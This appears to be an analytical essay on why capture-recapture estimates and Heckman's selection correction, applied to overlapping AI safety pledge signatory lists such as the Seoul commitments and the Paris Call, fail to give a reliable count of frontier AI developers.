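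The White House accord has six signatories, the Paris Call has ten, and they share two:

6 × 10 ÷ 2 = 30

Chapman's formula gives a total of about 25. The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call lists only nine companies, which lowers the first estimate to 27. If Google signed the Paris Call, the overlap would rise to three and that estimate would fall to 22. With an overlap this small, one signature or one clerical error can change the estimate by a quarter.

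The other pairs of lists give different totals.

| Pair of lists | Names shared | Simple formula | Chapman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul and EU Code | 9 | 48.9 | 47.3 |
| Seoul and Paris | 5 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| EU Code and White House | 4 | 33.0 | 31.2 |
| EU Code and Paris | 7 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| White House and Paris | 2 | 30.0 | 24.7 |
| Seoul and White House | 6 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Comparing pairs in this way is a common first check. *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France, used it to look for lists that influence each other. If the method suited the AI lists, the six totals would differ only by chance. They range from 20 to 49, and four of them are lower than 36, the number of companies known to have signed at least one commitment.

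Chance alone could explain much of that spread. Carmona and colleagues also give a formula for the 95% confidence interval around Chapman's estimate. For the White House and Paris lists, the interval runs from about 8 to 41. The lower end is impossible because the two lists together name 14 different companies. For Seoul and the EU Code, the interval is 32 to 63, which excludes the right answer. Intervals of this kind may also be too narrow. In simulations, *The Exact Hypergeometric Posterior Method for Accurate Inference of Population Size* found that a logarithmic version of Chapman's interval contains the true number less often than it should.

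### Wrong names push the estimate up

Capture–recapture assumes that every entry on each list is a true case. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that used hospital records, gives the size of the error when one of two lists includes false cases. The estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ precision, where precision is the share of that list's entries that are true cases.

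Both the White House accord and the Paris Call include wrong names by the one-year test. Five of the accord's six names are right, and two of the Paris Call's ten. The two names they share, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both right, so the two factors multiply:

(6 ÷ 5) × (10 ÷ 2) = 1.2 × 5 = 6

Without the wrong names, one list has five companies and the other has two, and the simple formula gives 5 × 2 ÷ 2 = 5. Including the wrong names raised the estimate sixfold, to 30.

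Researchers in Scotland had the same problem when they estimated how many people inject drugs, because one of their lists included people who had stopped injecting. According to *Incomplete contingency tables with censored cells*, analyses that ignored this gave significantly larger totals. Inflection AI is the equivalent on the Seoul list because it was near the frontier in 2023 and has since left it.

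### Linked lists and unequal chances push it down

Removing the wrong names leaves an estimate of five, half the true number. The Seoul list includes six of the ten developers and the EU Code includes four, all of whom are also on the Seoul list, so the formula gives an only slightly better estimate of 6 × 4 ÷ 4 = 6. Whenever everyone on the shorter list is also on the longer one, the formula returns the length of the longer list, as if no developer were missing from it.

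The overlap may be this large partly because the lists are not independent. If signing one pledge makes a company more likely to sign the next, the overlap is larger than chance would produce, and the estimate is too low. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied the extreme case, in which one service refers people directly to another. They call these people "precaptured", because their presence on the second list does not show how thoroughly that list covers everyone else.

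Organisers of AI pledges sometimes start from earlier ones. The UK government described the Seoul commitments as "building on Bletchley agreements with expanded list of signatories", referring to the November 2023 summit. Nobody has documented an organiser using one of the four main lists to compile another. But all six signatories of the White House accord had already joined the Seoul commitments, five at the summit in Seoul and Nvidia in February 2025. A company with a policy team that deals with governments is also easier to invite a second time.

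Signing one list can also make a company less likely to sign another. If some companies treated the White House accord as a substitute for the Paris Call, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. No company has given that as its reason for signing only one, and two shared names are too few to show it.

The formula also requires every developer to have the same chance of getting onto a given list. The hepatitis study did not meet the equivalent condition for patients, because both reporting systems caught a larger share of the children than of the older patients. This increased the overlap between the systems and made both look more complete than they were. Carmona and colleagues' separate estimates, 393 cases for patients under 15 and 959 for everyone else, add up to 1,352, which is 231 more than their single estimate for all ages.

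Statisticians who check the American census against a second survey face an error called correlation bias, and *The future of census coverage surveys* (2008) describes a large "doubly missing" population that neither count reaches. Dividing people into groups removes only a modest part of this error. Dividing AI developers into groups would help only if some members of each group had signed, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot appear on none of the four lists. At best, capture–recapture estimates the number of companies that might plausibly sign, and these three may have had almost no chance of appearing on any of the lists.

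### Company changes and mismatched names

Capture–recapture also assumes that nobody enters or leaves between the two counts. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, notes that children who came or went during two days of counting would have inflated its estimates. The AI lists span two and a half years, and Thinking Machines Lab did not exist when Britain and South Korea drew up the first Seoul list.

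Failing to match a name has the same effect. If a program treated xAI on the EU list and SpaceX on the White House list as two companies, the overlap would drop from four to three and the estimate would rise from 33 to 44.

### Whether more lists would solve it

These errors pull in opposite directions and might cancel, but nobody can tell from the lists how large each one is. Carmona and colleagues tried to check whether their two sources were independent. They calculated an odds ratio, which should be 1 for independent lists, and got 0.99. But one of the four numbers in that ratio was the estimated count of patients whom both systems missed. That estimate came from Chapman's formula, which assumes independence, so the ratio would have been close to 1 whether or not the sources were independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a Norwegian study,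 repeats a standard warning that researchers cannot directly test either independence or equal chances.

With three lists, a researcher can allow for links between each pair. The usual model still has to assume that any link between two of the lists is equally strong among companies on the third list and companies off it. Under that assumption, the number of companies missing from all three is

Three overlapping signatory lists, A, B and C, can be combined to estimate how many frontier AI developers are missing from all of them. The estimate is (only A × only B × only C × all three) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only), where each term is the number of frontier developers in that group. It assumes that the association between any two lists, measured as an odds ratio, is the same for developers on the third list as for those not on it.

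Let A be the Seoul list, B the EU Code and C the Paris Call. The White House accord would add nothing here, since all its signatories are on the Seoul list. The counts are

(11 × 11 × 3 × 5) ÷ (4 × 0 × 2),

which is infinite. The zero is there because every company that signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call also signed the EU Code. If a single company had skipped the EU Code and signed the other two, with the remaining counts unchanged, the formula would report 227 missing companies.

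Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* why better statistics cannot fix such data. Every estimate of this kind depends on an assumption about how the people on the lists relate to the people on none of them. Two models can fit the observed names equally well and give very different totals. The statisticians use civilian deaths in the Kosovo war as their example, and they advise researchers who cannot justify an assumption from the context to publish no estimate. That advice applies to the AI lists because their context gives reasons to reject every assumption the method needs.

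### Heckman's correction for self-selection

Capture–recapture does not account for why companies sign, but a method developed by the economist James Heckman in the 1970s does. In the standard example, a survey records pay only for people who have jobs. People who could earn more are more likely to take a job, so average pay among workers overstates what people in general could earn.

For signatory lists, capability takes the place of wages. Suppose a researcher has capability scores only for signatories and wants to predict the scores of non-signatories. *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) sets out Heckman's two steps, which apply here as follows.

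1. Using signatories and non-signatories, estimate each company's chance of signing from characteristics such as its size and country. The usual model is a probit, P(signs) = Φ(u), where u is a weighted sum of the characteristics and Φ(u) is the area under the normal bell curve to the left of u.
2. Using signatories only, fit an equation that predicts the score from the characteristics plus one extra term, c × λ. Here λ = φ(u) ÷ Φ(u), where φ(u) is the height of the bell curve at u. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio.

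The extra term measures how surprising a signature is. A company that signed when its estimated chance of signing was 90% has a λ of about 0.2, while one that signed when its chance was 20% has a λ of 1.4. Some factor the researcher did not measure probably pushed the second company to sign, and c measures how that factor relates to capability.

If companies sign partly because they are weak, c is negative. If c is −5, the surprising signatory should score about 7 points less than its size and country suggest, and the unsurprising one about 1 point less. The model also predicts that a company that had a 90% chance of signing but refused should score nearly 9 points more than its characteristics suggest.

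Heckman's method fits the problem with signatory lists better than counting fish in a pond does, but researchers here do not need it. It fills in outcomes that are missing for people outside the sample, and Epoch AI tests DeepSeek's models whether or not DeepSeek signs anything. Even where a score is missing, the method's first step requires the company's name and details, so it cannot find a developer that nobody has thought to include.

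### Does the host country help?

Heckman's method also works badly without a variable that affects whether a company signs but has no direct effect on its capability. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) points out that λ, although a curve, is often almost a straight line over most of the range that matters. If size and country determine both signing and capability, λ is then nearly a weighted sum of size and country, so the second step cannot separate the effect of selection from the effects of those two characteristics.

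Being based in the host country looks like a candidate. Hosts may favour their own companies when they send invitations, though only the Indian list gives much support for that. A summit's location does not affect the quality of any company's models.

However, host countries differ in how capable their AI companies are. Of the ten developers in the one-year set, six are American and four are Chinese. Being based in a host country is therefore associated with high capability for the White House accord but lower capability for Seoul, New Delhi and Paris, because none of the ten has its headquarters in South Korea, Britain, India or France. A model that used host status to explain signing but not capability would wrongly attribute some of these national differences to self-selection.

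A more careful design would compare the same company's decisions at home and abroad, holding nationality fixed. Two South Korean companies, Naver and Samsung, allow this comparison because they signed at home but signed none of the other three main texts. The White House accord provides nothing usable because no foreign company signed it. The probit in the first step therefore has no finite estimate of the host effect, and the fitted value keeps growing with each iteration.

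Even with a perfect variable, there are too few companies to estimate the correction reliably. Epoch AI's September data has scores for only 13 of the 20 Seoul signatories. An equation with terms for size, country, age and λ, plus a constant, would require estimating five numbers from those 13 companies. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes models that don't need the special variable, but the guarantees for its estimates describe what happens as a sample grows very large, and there are too few AI developers in the world for that to offer much reassurance.

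A government could create a suitable variable by listing the eligible companies, inviting half of them by lottery and publishing the names in both halves. The lottery would affect which companies signed but not how good their models were. However, the initial list of eligible companies would already be more useful for counting developers than the signatures.

### Filtering by hand

The remaining repair is to correct the names one at a time. It needs a test for frontier developers and a date, and then three rules:

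- Remove every company that fails the test on that date.
- Count each corporate group once. Google DeepMind belongs with Google, and xAI with SpaceX. Control is a workable criterion, so Microsoft and Inflection stay separate.
- Add every company that passes the test and is not on the list.

With the one-year test, the first rule removes 30 of the 36 companies on the four lists. The count of 36 already reflects the second rule, without which there would be 37 names. The third rule adds Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines Lab. The result is ten companies, all correctly included.

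The corrected list always matches the reference set, whatever list it starts from. The first rule keeps the names that appear in both, and the third adds the names that appear only in the reference set, so together they produce the whole reference set. Even a list of airlines would give the same ten companies, after removing every airline and adding the ten AI developers. The Paris Call gives them after eight removals and eight additions.

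All the information in the answer comes from the test. To apply the third rule, a researcher must already have looked for capable developers beyond the list, and so no longer needs the list. Stopping after the removals does use the list and gives six companies, but that count depends on who signed, which is the problem the filter was supposed to remove.

Researchers can still use the lists to find developers to test. Seven Seoul signatories have no score in the September data, and the latest scored models from Microsoft and Amazon date from December 2024. Their signatures are a reason to check whether the reference set has missed a developer. A researcher may first come across an obscure start-up such as Magic on a government list.

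### What a longer list means

A signatory list shows how many companies have made a particular commitment, subject to the occasional clerical mistake. Twenty companies have promised to publish a safety framework under the Seoul text. The Government of the Netherlands' copy of the Paris Call commits frontier developers to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That copy lists nine companies, while Canada's lists ten. Calculating the share of frontier developers that have made either commitment also requires a reference set of frontier developers for the denominator.

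Changes in the number of names on a list also show changes in its reach. The Seoul list grew from 16 names to 20 in February 2025, when Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined. MLex emphasised the increase in Chinese companies, which was fair because their number rose from one to three.

By the one-year test, none of the four companies was a frontier developer on the day Britain added it, so it would be wrong to count the additions as four companies reaching the frontier. Six other companies reached it between the summit and that update. Four of those six had signed in May 2024, before they qualified, so the list did not grow when they reached the frontier, and the other two never signed.

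Since then the list has stayed at 20 names, although five developers have joined or left the leading group.

A list can grow because an organiser invites more companies, a company changes its mind, or an official belatedly updates a web page. Readers must compare the date a company signed with the dates of its models to tell whether a new name is also a new frontier developer. If Microsoft signed the White House accord next month, the list would grow from six names to seven, but the number of frontier developers would stay the same.
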